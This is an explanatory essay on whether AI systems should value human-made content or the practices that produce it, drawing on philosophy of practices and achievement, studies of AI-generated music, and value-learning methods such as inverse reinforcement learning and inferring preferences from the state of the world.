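# Should AI systems value human-made content or the human activities that produce it?

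## What the question asks

People make songs, posts, pictures and proofs through activities that many of them also care about, such as playing music, talking with friends and doing research. An AI system that acts on human values could protect the things people make or the activities that produce them. For most of history this choice hardly mattered, because the things came only from the activities. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, now supplies the things without the activities. Deciding which of the two a system should value is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

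Aristotle drew this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that among the ends people pursue, "some are activities, others are products apart from the activities that produce them", and that where there is a separate product, it is by nature better than the activity. Shipbuilding aims at a vessel and medicine at health. It is less obvious that singing aims at a recording in the same way.

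### The town choir

Suppose a town has a choir of forty people. They rehearse in a hall that the council rents for them, and they put about ten recordings a year on the town's website, where residents play them. The council gives an AI system control of its music budget and tells it to look after the town's music. The system works from the recordings, the play counts and the accounts. A year later, a generator comes on the market that can produce any number of choral recordings as good as the choir's for almost nothing.

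A system instructed to value the town's music could now take that to mean the recordings or the forty people singing together on Thursdays. On the first reading, it should buy the generator, and it may well stop paying for the hall. On the second, a full archive does nothing to make up for an empty hall. The council's actions before the generator arrived fit both readings, because each pound it spent on the hall bought both singing and recordings.

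Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst: The Call* describes an exhibition that ran in London from October 2024 to February 2025. The two artists wrote a songbook, recorded fifteen community choirs across the UK with the gallery's team, and used the recordings to train choral AI models. The choristers joined an experimental data trust, meant to share power between the people who contribute training data and the people who use the models. Herndon and Dryhurst wanted to make the production of training data into art, not to replace the choirs, but someone who did want to replace them could presumably start from the same kind of recordings.

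### The terms

An *artifact*, or piece of content, is a finished thing that a person or machine makes, such as a song, a post, a picture or a proof. A *practice* is a shared human activity with its own skills and standards of excellence. The term comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. His *After Virtue* defines a practice as a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity" in which people realize goods internal to the activity by trying to meet its standards. In doing so, they extend their own abilities and their idea of what the activity is for.

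The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains internal goods through MacIntyre's example of chess. An adult gives a child candy for playing and more candy for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, the child has every reason to cheat. Once the child enjoys the play itself, cheating defeats the purpose. Candy, like money and fame, is an external good that one can get in other ways, whereas the goods of playing chess well come only from playing chess. MacIntyre counts chess and farming as practices but not tic-tac-toe or planting turnips, and is vague about how to tell the difference. Choral singing seems a clear case of a practice because newcomers learn from older members and accept standards that they did not set.

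Something has *final value* if it is worth having for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is worth having because of what it leads to. One thing can have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) takes this pairing from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, and reports Shelly Kagan's suggestion that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake. That value would come from the pen's history, since any other pen writes as well. A resident could value a recording in the same way because the town's own singers made it. By contrast, the *output-oriented account*, a term from Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026), holds that a way of making things matters only because of the quality or usefulness of what it produces. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues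 against a sharp line between means and ends in mathematics and friendship, but the question is hard to state without that distinction.

The remaining terms are technical. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to outcomes or courses of events, and training pushes the system to make that number large. To say that a system "values" singing means only that singing raises the number, other things being equal. It implies nothing about feelings. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions that leads to an outcome:

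$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

Here each $s$ is a state of the world and each $a$ an action. A reward function that depends only on what the town's archive holds on December 31 gives ten recordings the same score however they got there. A reward function over $\tau$ can give a higher score to a year in which forty people sang. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants, as play counts might stand in for the town's enjoyment of its music. Proxies also occur outside software. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour cite a September 2026 declaration in which more than two dozen Fields medalists called problem-solving in mathematics "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

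*Value learning* means inferring what people care about from their behavior, judgments or products, so that an AI system can act on it. An early proposal, which GreaterWrong's *value learning* quotes, starts from uncertainty. The designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes, much like reward functions) and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's history of interactions $h$. The agent then rates an action $a$ by its expected score across the whole pool:

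$$V(a) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid h, a\,]$$

In the choir's town, one $U$ might count good recordings and another might count evenings of singing, and the system's choice about the hall depends on the probability of each. Current methods differ mainly in the evidence they use. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains that inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would account for expert demonstrations, while reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, relies on people's stated preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "value learning" more narrowly, to mean learning from human examples how well decisions accord with values, and treats discovering which values a society holds as a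 separate problem.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says an AI system should "care about how people make things" might be making any of three claims, each of which would require a quite different system.

The *evidence claim* holds that a system should model how people produced its data in order to read the data correctly. Suppose the choir's recording of a carol goes flat in the last verse. The singers may have tried to stay in tune and failed, or they may have gone flat on purpose. The sound is the same either way, so the system has to assume something about the singers to interpret it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) generalizes this problem. Behavior comes from a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Many different pairs produce the same behavior, and choosing the simplest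 pair does not identify the reasonable one. Nor can a system safely assume that people value most what they choose most often. In experiments with human subjects, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found little support for the idea that people make this inference about each other.

The same reasoning applies to what people leave behind. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) has a robot infer what a person, Alice, wants from the condition of a room in which she has already been acting for some time. The robot can learn only from things her wishes would have affected, so a carpet that would look the same whatever Alice thought of carpets is no evidence. All of this concerns accuracy, which a company that only wanted to imitate the choir would need as much as the council does.

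The *supply claim* holds that a system should keep producers going because future content depends on them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) makes this case for the web. When an AI agent reads a publisher's pages and summarizes them for the user, the publisher gets no click or page view. The paper argues that as machines write more of the web, an economic model that treats machine and human text alike gives journalists and researchers no incentive to do the work that the content's quality depends on. On this argument, journalists matter because of what they supply. That can justify spending a great deal on them, but only for as long as what they supply is needed.

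The *final-value claim* is that a system should value the activity for its own sake. In the choir's town, the system's objective would count the singing directly, even if the recordings added nothing. The justification may still be about people, for example that residents care about the singing, as long as the singing's value does not depend on the recordings.

A system can accept the evidence claim and the supply claim and still reject the final-value claim. Suppose its reward function counts only the good recordings available to residents over the next thirty years, within the budget. To learn what "good" means, the system models the singers carefully, treating the flat verse as a mistake and discounting plays by the singers' relatives. It also predicts that the choir will fold without its hall, so it pays the rent, say £6,000 a year for ten recordings. At this point, an observer could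 easily think the system values choirs for their own sake. Then the generator arrives and offers ten equally good recordings for £50. The system cancels the hall under the same reward function, because the choir is no longer the cheapest source of recordings.

The evidence claim can lead to the final-value claim, which is probably why people conflate them. A value learner that interprets its data well might conclude that residents care about the singing itself, and then give it weight. But this requires both that conclusion and a design that lets the conclusion change the system's objective. Without such a design, the system in the example could know how much the Thursday singing matters to the singers and use that fact only to predict attendance.

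### The substitution case

While the town still needs the choir for its recordings, the supply claim and the final-value claim support the same action, so nobody can tell from the system's behavior which claim it follows. A *substitution case*, in which a machine can supply equally good content without the human activity, separates the two claims. In the strict version, the machine can do this indefinitely without new human recordings to maintain its quality. Only the final-value claim then gives a reason to keep the choir.

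G. E. Moore proposed an earlier, more drastic test in ethics. To find out what is good in itself, he asked which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The substitution case leaves the town as it is and removes only one reason for keeping the choir, which makes it easier to judge but less conclusive. A choir may also keep lonely people company or teach children to read music. Those reasons are instrumental too, and they remain after the generator arrives because they never depended on the recordings. So someone who would still keep the choir has rejected the supply claim as a full explanation of its value, but has not yet shown that singing has final value. To show that, they would also have to imagine substitutes for the company and the lessons, and ask whether they would still keep the choir.

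"Equally good" must mean that the two versions sound equally good to listeners who do not know the source. A resident who treasures a recording for its history, as Kagan treasures Lincoln's pen, will deny that the generator's version is equal, because it lacks that history. This resident holds a third position, that the recording matters for its own sake and the singing matters as part of what the recording is.

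Many uses of AI do not substitute for human activity. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) distinguishes AI as a substitute, which directly produces content for a person to present or edit, from AI as a complement, which helps a person brainstorm or combine ideas while they continue to create. If the choir's arranger asks a chatbot for ideas about a difficult bridge passage, forty people still sing it on Thursday. The paper predicts some loss of human variety from complementary use too, though probably a smaller one.

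Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour retell an example of completed substitution from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 about central heating replacing the hearth. The hearth gave warmth, but it also held together household practices such as chopping and carrying wood, tending the fire and gathering round it. Central heating supplies only the warmth, and once a home has it, those practices can look like an inefficient way of getting warm. Many people must have been glad to stop chopping wood, but the output-oriented account and the final-value claim disagree about whether the households lost anything, and the example does not settle the disagreement.

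### Why the question became practical

A century ago, a philosopher could have described the choir's generator, but no council could have bought one, and a gramophone record still needed a singer. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour name the camera and the autopen (a machine that reproduces signatures) as narrower precedents. Generative models widened the range of things a machine could supply. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) asks why human creation should still matter if the outputs are already novel, valuable and aesthetically effective. At least for recorded music, that condition is no longer far-fetched.

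*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) is the best-designed test of this. The researchers paired songs that users of the music generator Suno had posted on Reddit with songs by independent human artists, and asked people which song in each pair was AI-generated. After inattentive participants were excluded, 308 listeners remained. Among answers that picked one song, 53% were right when the pairs were random, which is no better than guessing, and 66% were right when the two songs closely resembled each other. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better. So the AI recordings could pass as human-made, though not with everyone and not under close comparison. The songs dated from 2023 to early 2025, and songs from newer generators are presumably harder to detect.

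The music streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that, in a much larger survey, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. This figure is more striking but harder to interpret. According to the Oman Observer's *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing* (2025), each participant heard two AI-generated clips and one human-made clip. Guessing which clip was human-made would succeed a third of the time, and flipping a coin for each clip would get all three right one time in eight, so a 3% success rate is well below chance either way. Most likely many participants assumed that people had made everything they heard, so the result probably reflects their expectations as much as their hearing. Neither study shows that a generator can match a particular choir, and music can pass as human-made without being as good, but a town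 could now run the experiment.

It would also have to settle why the choir's hall is worth paying for, a question it could previously leave alone. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that people can rely on the same text for years without agreeing on why it is worth having, and that a technological shortcut exposes the disagreement. Similarly, councillors who wanted recordings for the website and councillors who wanted their neighbors to have somewhere to sing could all vote for the rent, but they will vote differently once the generator is on the market.

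## Reasons to value the making and reasons to value only the result

Before the councillors vote on the choir's rent, they have to work out what the rent has paid for besides recordings. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour sort the possible answers by function. Writing a text can provide evidence about its author (evidential), develop the author's skill or judgment (formative), or be part of what the text is (constitutive). They write mostly about text but expect the same pattern in images, music and video.

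### Evidence, formation and constitution

A prospective student's carefully tailored email to a professor describes the student's research. It also shows that the student spent an evening reading the professor's papers, which a student with little interest would rarely do. Economists call this costly signaling. A signal is informative when it is harder to send for people who lack the trait it indicates. AI shrinks that difference in difficulty.

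Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say that half the students who might write are serious, and that 80% of the serious ones and 10% of the others send a tailored email. A professor who receives one can then be fairly sure about its author:

$$P(\text{serious} \mid \text{email}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89$$

If chatbots raise the other students' rate to 70%, the same email supports a probability of only 0.53. This is true even if its author never used a chatbot, because the inference depends on what everyone else could have sent. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour note that people who judge others by their texts, such as teachers, employers and editors, often feel this loss immediately. The serious students also lose something, since a good email no longer sets them apart.

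A student essay is evidence of what the student knows, but teachers often assign essays because students come to understand an argument by formulating and revising it. Similarly, a judge who must give written reasons has to deliberate. If a machine writes the reasons, the judgment may be better written but the decision less considered. The loss of learning mostly harms the person who skips the writing, especially a novice, and the institutions that are supposed to train novices. The harm appears slowly, since a scholar who never developed judgment can still submit papers this year but may be a poor reviewer and mentor in ten years.

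An autograph shows the constitutive function most clearly. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of Bob Dylan's *The Philosophy of Modern Song* compared photographs online and found that their signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen. The publisher offered refunds, and Dylan apologized for "an error in judgment". Nothing was wrong with how the signatures looked, but the fans wanted copies that Dylan had signed himself. Law has many similar cases, because words make a valid will or statute only if people produce them by the required procedure.

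Recipients may not notice a constitutive loss for years, since the making usually leaves no visible trace in the thing. The Dylan fans found out only because they compared copies. People disagree about whether the fans had lost anything before then. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will say no, and a collector will probably say yes. Producers can also lose something. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour imagine a language model that perfectly simulates what a citizen would have written in a public comment on a proposed regulation. The agency gets the content it needs without the citizen taking part.

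An apology can serve all three functions. It may show that the writer cares, make the writer think about the other person's hurt, and count as an apology only because the person who did the harm composed it. So when people object to a machine-written message, it is often unclear which function they think is missing. After a shooting at Michigan State University in 2023, Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent its students a condolence email with a note saying that ChatGPT had helped to write it, and students were upset. They may have thought that the staff did not care, that the staff had avoided thinking about the deaths, or that a generated message was not really a condolence.

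### When people relied on one text for different reasons

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call it *first-order decoupling* when a machine supplies the text without the human process. In *second-order decoupling*, which can follow, reasons that had all supported one practice begin to support different ones, as happened to the councillors.

Their examples are older than chatbots. In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, authorized an autopen to sign legislation. This is harmless if a presidential signature only authenticates a decision the President has already made, but not if signing in person is part of the procedure that turns a bill into law. Nobody had to choose between these views while presidents signed by hand. The White House relied on a 2005 Justice Department opinion that the President could delegate the signing but not the decision. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received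 millions of automated comments during its rulemaking on net neutrality. These were mostly a nuisance if public comments exist to give an agency information and arguments, but they spoiled the practice if a comment is supposed to show that a citizen cared enough to write.

The same division appears in theories of "hard look" review, under which American courts require agencies to explain their regulations in detail. One theory holds that drafting the explanation forces the agency to deliberate. A rival signaling theory holds that the explanation takes substantial resources to produce, so an agency's willingness to produce it shows how much the agency wants the policy. The two theories have the same implications for what agencies should do until drafting becomes easy. After that, a court that follows the signaling theory could look at what else the agency has put into the regulation, such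 as political capital. That would restore the signal but would not make the agency deliberate.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions usually to repair the evidential function first. A teacher has to give grades this week, whatever the essays now show. Evaluators also tend to have more say over the new rules than the novices who lose the chance to develop their skills, and a missing signal is easier to point to than a skill that somebody will lack in ten years. So schools bring in oral exams, which show what a student understands but don't require the student to construct and revise an argument. A chatbot that teaches by asking questions might support learning, but it would not show the teacher what the student can do alone.

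Some early cases fit the prediction. Employers are putting less weight on cover letters and more on interviews and work trials, some colleges have moved to oral exams, and at least one newsroom now makes reporters pitch their stories by phone. But these cases are too few to show that institutions generally neglect formation. The functions are also probably less separate in practice than the prediction implies. For example, a student who expects twenty minutes of questions about the causes of the First World War has a strong reason to learn them.

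A further, more worrying prediction is that institutions may start to describe a practice as if it had only ever been about its output. Hospitals, for example, are deploying AI scribes to write clinical notes. Writing a note makes a trainee pull scattered information together and commit to an assessment, but a hospital that thinks of notes as records will not count losing that exercise as a loss. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also describe how a journal might do the same out of frustration. Its editors cannot tell how much of a paper AI wrote, so they decide to judge papers only by their contribution to the field, which means that authors no longer need to do the work themselves.

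### Goods that include the making

The constitutive function most needs a philosophical defense, because evidence and formation are plainly useful. Its defenders have to explain why it should matter how a thing came about, apart from what it shows and teaches.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product need not be worth anything. Being at the top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement, and a helicopter trip to the same spot would hardly be one. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying shoelaces is no achievement for most people but is one for someone with one arm. Competence makes the result creditable to the person, even where luck helped, as it did with penicillin. If this is right, a machine that supplies the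 product has supplied only one component of the achievement.

People mostly try to avoid difficulty, so we still need to explain why it should be good. Bradford appeals to perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristic human capacities is good in itself. On this account, difficult activity is good because it extensively exercises one of these capacities, the will, while competence exercises reason. The account seems weakest when excellence is effortless. It implies that a soprano who finds a solo easy achieves less by singing it than a beginner who struggles through, but many listeners would say the soprano exercised human capacities better. Bradford could perhaps count the soprano's years of training as part of the process.

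Climbing also appears in Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical study of games. As Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour report the example, someone who uses ropes has still climbed the mountain, but someone who arrives by helicopter has not. On Suits's theory, players of a game accept rules that forbid the most efficient means because those rules make the activity possible. The Marginalian (2026) summarizes the ways to get this wrong: triflers recognize the rules but not the goal, cheats recognize the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognize neither. A system that scored only arrivals at the summit would always choose the helicopter. Suits's argument is persuasive for games, but it doesn't cover activities such as bridge-building, which engineers can do without forbidding themselves efficient means.

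Alasdair MacIntyre counts portrait painting as a practice, along with farming, physics and family life. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from *After Virtue*, he finds two kinds of internal good in it. The first is the excellence of the products, meaning both the painters' performance and the portraits themselves. The second is "the good of a certain kind of life", which a painter discovers by pursuing that excellence. MacIntyre's account therefore supports valuing both the making and the result. Painters who stopped caring whether their portraits were any good would lose the second good along with the first. An image generator that made superb portraits would provide, at most, the part of the first good that lies in the portraits themselves.

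MacIntyre also argues that external goods such as money and fame always belong to somebody, and that the more one person has, the less there typically is for others. Internal goods benefit everyone who takes part. When Turner transformed the painting of seascapes, or W. G. Grace the art of batting in cricket, the whole community of the practice benefited. But On Work's *On MacIntyre*, a guide to writing about the philosopher, quotes Keith Breen's observation that for MacIntyre external goods "genuinely are goods", and that fishing and farming serve external ends as well as internal ones. Practices also depend on institutions that handle money, as the choir depends on the council for its hall.

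In *The Arts of Action*, Nguyen (2020) describes arts in which makers appreciate their own activity rather than a product. He distinguishes *object arts*, such as painting, where the beauty is in the work, from *process arts*, where the beauty is in what the participants do and the object or set of rules exists to bring that out. When a climbing route goes well, Nguyen writes, "it is I who am graceful". Social tango is a process art, since the couple dance for each other and for themselves. Contact improvisation, in which dancers lean and fall on one another, is also a process art. Experienced dancers can be boring to watch because they attend to a sensation that spectators do not have. Beginners often give spectacular performances, so someone who judged only the result would rank them higher.

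The best example in the paper may be the Belgian cookbook writer Ruth Van Waerebeek's memory of childhood waffle dinners. Twelve relatives shared one waffle-maker, and she most fondly remembers the hours of argument over who had the right to the next waffle. Four more waffle-makers would have made more waffles, but they would also have ended those arguments.

Nguyen counts musical performances among the object arts, because an audience attends to something outside itself, but also says that most real art mixes the two forms. A choir seems to mix them, since the audience at its Christmas concert attends to the performance as an object, while the singers on a Thursday attend partly to their own singing. The taxonomy concerns how a process relates to an artifact, which leaves a gap for singing like Thursday's. If the choir never recorded a note, the singing would have no artifact to authenticate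 or constitute, yet the singers would have lost very little.

Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, is concerned with everything that surrounds the making. He distinguishes a *thing*, which people cannot separate from its setting and from their dealings with it, from a *device*, which delivers one commodity and hides how it does so. The hearth is a thing, and central heating is a device that makes warmth instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy. Even the coldness of the old stove marked the start of the morning. Nobody designed the stove to do that, or to give each member of the family a job, so nobody would have listed either function when ordering its replacement. A council that plans to list the choir's functions and buy a substitute for each one could miss some in the same way.

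Borgmann also draws on the memoir of George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights. Sturt's men knew the local timber and the slope of each customer's fields, and shaped each wagon accordingly. After machines were introduced, the work became "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". Sturt thought no wage could make up for the lost satisfaction. His memoir is good evidence of what one trade lost, but it is the shop owner's account of his workmen's experience. A farmer who needed a wagon might also have cared more about the surer results.

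### The case for results

The output-oriented account does not require valuing artifacts for their own sake. The forum post *It's OK to be biased towards humans* remarks that a book of wondrous theorems floating in an empty universe would be a worthless lump of carbon until someone read it. Results matter because people use them, and those people are usually not the makers.

A patient with pneumonia needs the right antibiotic, and a driver on a bridge needs the bridge to stay up. MacIntyre lists medicine among the practices, so surgeons presumably find internal goods in surgery. But if a machine had half the surgeons' complication rate, a hospital that kept them operating for the sake of those goods would be using its patients as a means. The evidential function doesn't justify keeping the surgeons, because a record of outcomes is better evidence of competence than visible effort. The constitutive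 function hardly applies, since few patients want their diagnosis to be somebody's achievement. The best reason to keep doctors practicing is formation, because doctors who no longer diagnose may become unable to catch the machine's mistakes, which would put future patients at risk. That is a good reason to keep training doctors, but it still concerns results, and a hospital could train them on supervised cases while the machine treated everyone else.

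A defendant needs a correct verdict, much as a patient needs a correct diagnosis. Unlike a diagnosis, though, a judgment has authority partly because an authorized judge reached it through the legal process. A perfect prediction of what the judge would have written lacks that authority.

Much making is also drudgery, and the people who praise it are not always the people who do it. Borgmann concedes that people often found the hearth's extra demands burdensome, and the feudal lords and ladies in the same chapter left such burdens to servants. Bradford faces the similar objection that washing clothes in a basin with a washboard is very difficult, and so an achievement, but surely nobody has a reason to start doing it. Bradford replies that valuing difficulty for its own sake is not so strange, since people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. Bradford adds that more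 pressing obligations often outweigh this value. The reply works for hobbies, which people can stop when they become a chore, but most people who washed clothes by hand could not stop.

Drudgery is hardest to defend when it serves only as evidence. If applicants write cover letters merely to prove their interest, a quicker way to prove it would leave everyone better off. Drudgery's formative value depends on who does it. Writing up a hundred patients may teach a trainee to reason but teach a physician with twenty years' experience almost nothing. The argument against drudgery is weakest when its function is constitutive, because the effort can be part of what is given. Someone who finds a condolence letter hard to write, and writes it anyway, gives the recipient something that an effortless letter would not contain.

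History also seems to favor the output-oriented side, since practices have absorbed many tools. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* recounts that people disputed whether photography was an art almost as soon as it appeared. It did not fit the common idea that an artist conceives, plans and then executes a work. Nobody seriously disputes photography's status now. Painters lost much of the market for likenesses, but they kept painting, with other aims. The paper also questions whether the old idea ever described artists well. Apprentices worked on the *Mona Lisa*, possibly more than Leonardo did, and West African griots largely see their work as preservation, though their societies celebrate them for creative skill. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept part of this. They measure losses against how people made things before generative AI, which already involved search engines and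 other tools, and they say that anyone who claims a loss must explain why the displaced activity is still essential.

This history shows that the evidential and constitutive functions can adapt, since evaluators find new evidence and conventions about what counts as signing or climbing change. It is less reassuring about formation, because a tool can remove the easy tasks on which people used to learn the hard ones. There is also a selection effect, because painting and photography are famous for having survived, whereas few people now can say what was lost with the wheelwright's shop. The camera also created a new practice with its own skills and standards. Writing prompts for an image generator may become one too, and some people already put great effort into it, but some lost practices may have no successor.

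The last argument is that protecting an activity may freeze it, or force one group's tastes on everyone else. MacIntyre supplies premises for both worries. He holds that the goals of a practice are never fixed for all time, so a council that permanently funded weekly carol singing might preserve the habit but end the practice. He also holds that people without experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods. Taken literally, this would leave the singers to decide how much their singing is worth to a town that might prefer a skate park. Borgmann's stove raises the same problem within a family, where the mother built the fire, the children filled the firebox and the father cut the wood, though some mothers must have wanted a different job.

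All three functions are open to this objection. A school that insists on handwritten essays to get trustworthy evidence makes life harder for students who cannot easily write by hand. A profession can call a hazing ritual formative. People also disagree about what makes an apology genuine, so any official answer will override somebody's. One good reply is that supporting an activity need not mean prescribing it. A council that pays for a hall can leave the singers free to change what they sing there. Another good reply is that valuing only results is also a taste. A council that closed the hall because recordings had become cheap would be favoring listeners over singers.

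### Which goods favor which side

Someone who values only results can accept much of this by counting more things as results, including any judgment people develop by writing essays and any happiness singers get from singing. This view is broader than the output-oriented account as Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour define it, which covers only the artifact, but it still treats the making as a means. The evidential and formative functions fit this broader view easily, and so do some constitutive cases. For example, a legal system might require witnesses for a will only because this prevents forgery.

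The wider view fails where nobody can describe the result without mentioning the making. MacIntyre calls a means internal to an end when the end "cannot be adequately characterized independently of a characterization of the means". Warmth is an independent result, since a thermometer can confirm it whatever the source. Having climbed Everest, having played a game of chess and having received an apology from the person who did the harm are not independent in this way, so a substitute for the activity would reach a different end.

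By this test, the result matters more than the making for medicines, diagnoses, bridges, heating, clean clothes and most paperwork. People can describe what they need from these things without mentioning who made them or how, and bad ones harm people who had no share in the pleasure of making them. What people learn by making these things matters mainly as a safeguard, so how much of it is worth preserving depends on how likely the machine is to fail and whether anyone else could take over.

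There is a stronger case for valuing the making than for valuing only the result in games and sports, social dancing, singing together, friendship, apologies, condolences and autographs, and in public participation when the point is that citizens take part. Drudgery is a smaller objection to most of these, because people can usually decline them. Borgmann draws roughly the same line in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, which contains the chapter on the hearth. He argues that technology served people well against hunger and disease, but leads them to effortless and thoughtless consumption when they turn to it for richer experiences. "Thoughtless" seems unfair to someone who listens closely to a record. His point about hunger and disease seems right, and it is a large concession from a critic of technology.

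Many disputed cases fall between these groups. A student essay is practice for the student and evidence for the teacher, but almost nobody needs the essay itself. A judge's reasons must be correct, considered and authoritative. Journalism and scholarship inform readers who may not care how the work was made, but doing the work also trains the people who will check later claims. Mathematicians now disagree publicly about how much of their field serves that second purpose. In such cases, a single verdict for the whole practice is likely to be wrong, and it makes more sense to decide by person and occasion. For example, a trainee might write a clinical note to learn how, while a senior physician uses an AI scribe.

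The choir also belongs in this middle group, because it benefits both the people who listen to its recordings and those who sing on Thursdays. The generator is cheap enough that the council could pay for both it and the hall. If the council can afford only one, it will need to know how much the town cares about the recordings and how much it cares about the singing, and the play counts cover only the recordings.

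## What value learning can infer from human-made data

The council could ask its AI system to work out what the town cares about from what residents have made and done. The system would have to reason backward, from the data to the values that led people to produce it. Bayes' rule gives the form of that reasoning:

$$P(\text{values} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{values, how the data was made}) \times P(\text{values})$$

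The last factor, the prior, is the probability of each hypothesis about people's values before the system sees the data. The factor before it, the likelihood, is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Values alone don't determine the likelihood, because people with the same values make different things when their skills, tools and incentives differ. So the system also needs a *production model*, an account of how people's values and circumstances led to the things it observes.

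### Ten pictures

Suppose that makers post ten pictures on a photo-sharing site, seven landscapes and three portraits. Either the makers all prefer landscapes or they all prefer portraits, and the system starts with even odds. If makers post what they like, let those who prefer landscapes post a landscape 70% of the time and those who prefer portraits 30% of the time. The odds that these makers prefer landscapes are then

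$$\frac{0.7^7 \times 0.3^3}{0.3^7 \times 0.7^3} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^4 \approx 30$$

Now suppose that the site shows landscapes to more people, and makers want an audience. Those who prefer landscapes post them 80% of the time, and those who prefer portraits post them 60% of the time. The same ten pictures give odds of

$$\frac{0.8^7 \times 0.2^3}{0.6^7 \times 0.4^3} \approx 0.94$$

Seven landscapes in ten posts is almost no evidence either way, because on this site one kind of maker would post about eight in ten and the other about six.

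Collecting more pictures doesn't fix a wrong production model. With 100 pictures in the same proportions, the first model gives odds of hundreds of trillions to one that the makers prefer landscapes, while the second gives about one to two. A system that wrongly assumed the first model would become more confident as its data grew. A system that treated the two models as equally likely would get odds of about two to one from the original ten pictures. To do better, it would need evidence about the makers' circumstances, such as the pictures they took but never posted.

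### Methods that model the people behind the data

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrations. It uses a simple model of how people produce those demonstrations, in which they act as they do because it gets them a high reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed the method in 2000 to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that could act well in the same domain.

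Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each behavior as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, which the person may never have listed. A grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the trajectory that it stands for. The person chooses better options more often:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

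The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks it 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have done it. When someone switches a robot off, the other option was to leave it alone. Switching it off stands for what the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can then learn that the person preferred it to stand still.

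The main risk, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system assumes the wrong set of options. Suppose a resident plays one of the choir's recordings on a Thursday evening. A system might infer that the resident would rather listen than sing. But if the choir only admits people who can read music, and this resident can't, singing with the choir wasn't an option.

Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues removed the observed behavior altogether in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, where the robot has only the state of Alice's room to go on. Alice has asked it to go to a purple door and forgotten to mention a vase on the shortest path. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around for some time, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference in three steps. For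 a candidate reward function with parameters $\theta$, it considers every past that could have ended in the observed state $s_0$. It calculates how probable each past $\tau$ would be if Alice had roughly maximized that reward, and adds up the results:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

It then adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed state as probable as possible. The robot acts on a weighted sum of this inferred reward and its explicit instructions.

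The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds against three other robots. The first followed its instructions literally. To avoid side effects, the second also penalized any change, and the third also penalized changes that put states out of reach. The algorithm went around the vase. It inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more, which none of the other robots did. It also put a battery into a toy train that nobody had told it to keep running. It failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because an intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it. It succeeded in the same room when the researchers didn't tell it where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she would have broken the vase.

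Two of the successes are less reassuring than they look. In the train world, one battery was missing and the train was running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state. In the apple world, it inferred a small reward for carrying apples as well as one for having them in the basket. The researchers call the reward for carrying spurious, which they could know because they had written Alice's reward themselves. But an Alice who enjoyed carrying apples could have left the same basket. The algorithm also assumes that reward depends on features of states and not on actions, so it could infer that Alice enjoyed picking apples only if someone had included a feature that recorded the picking.

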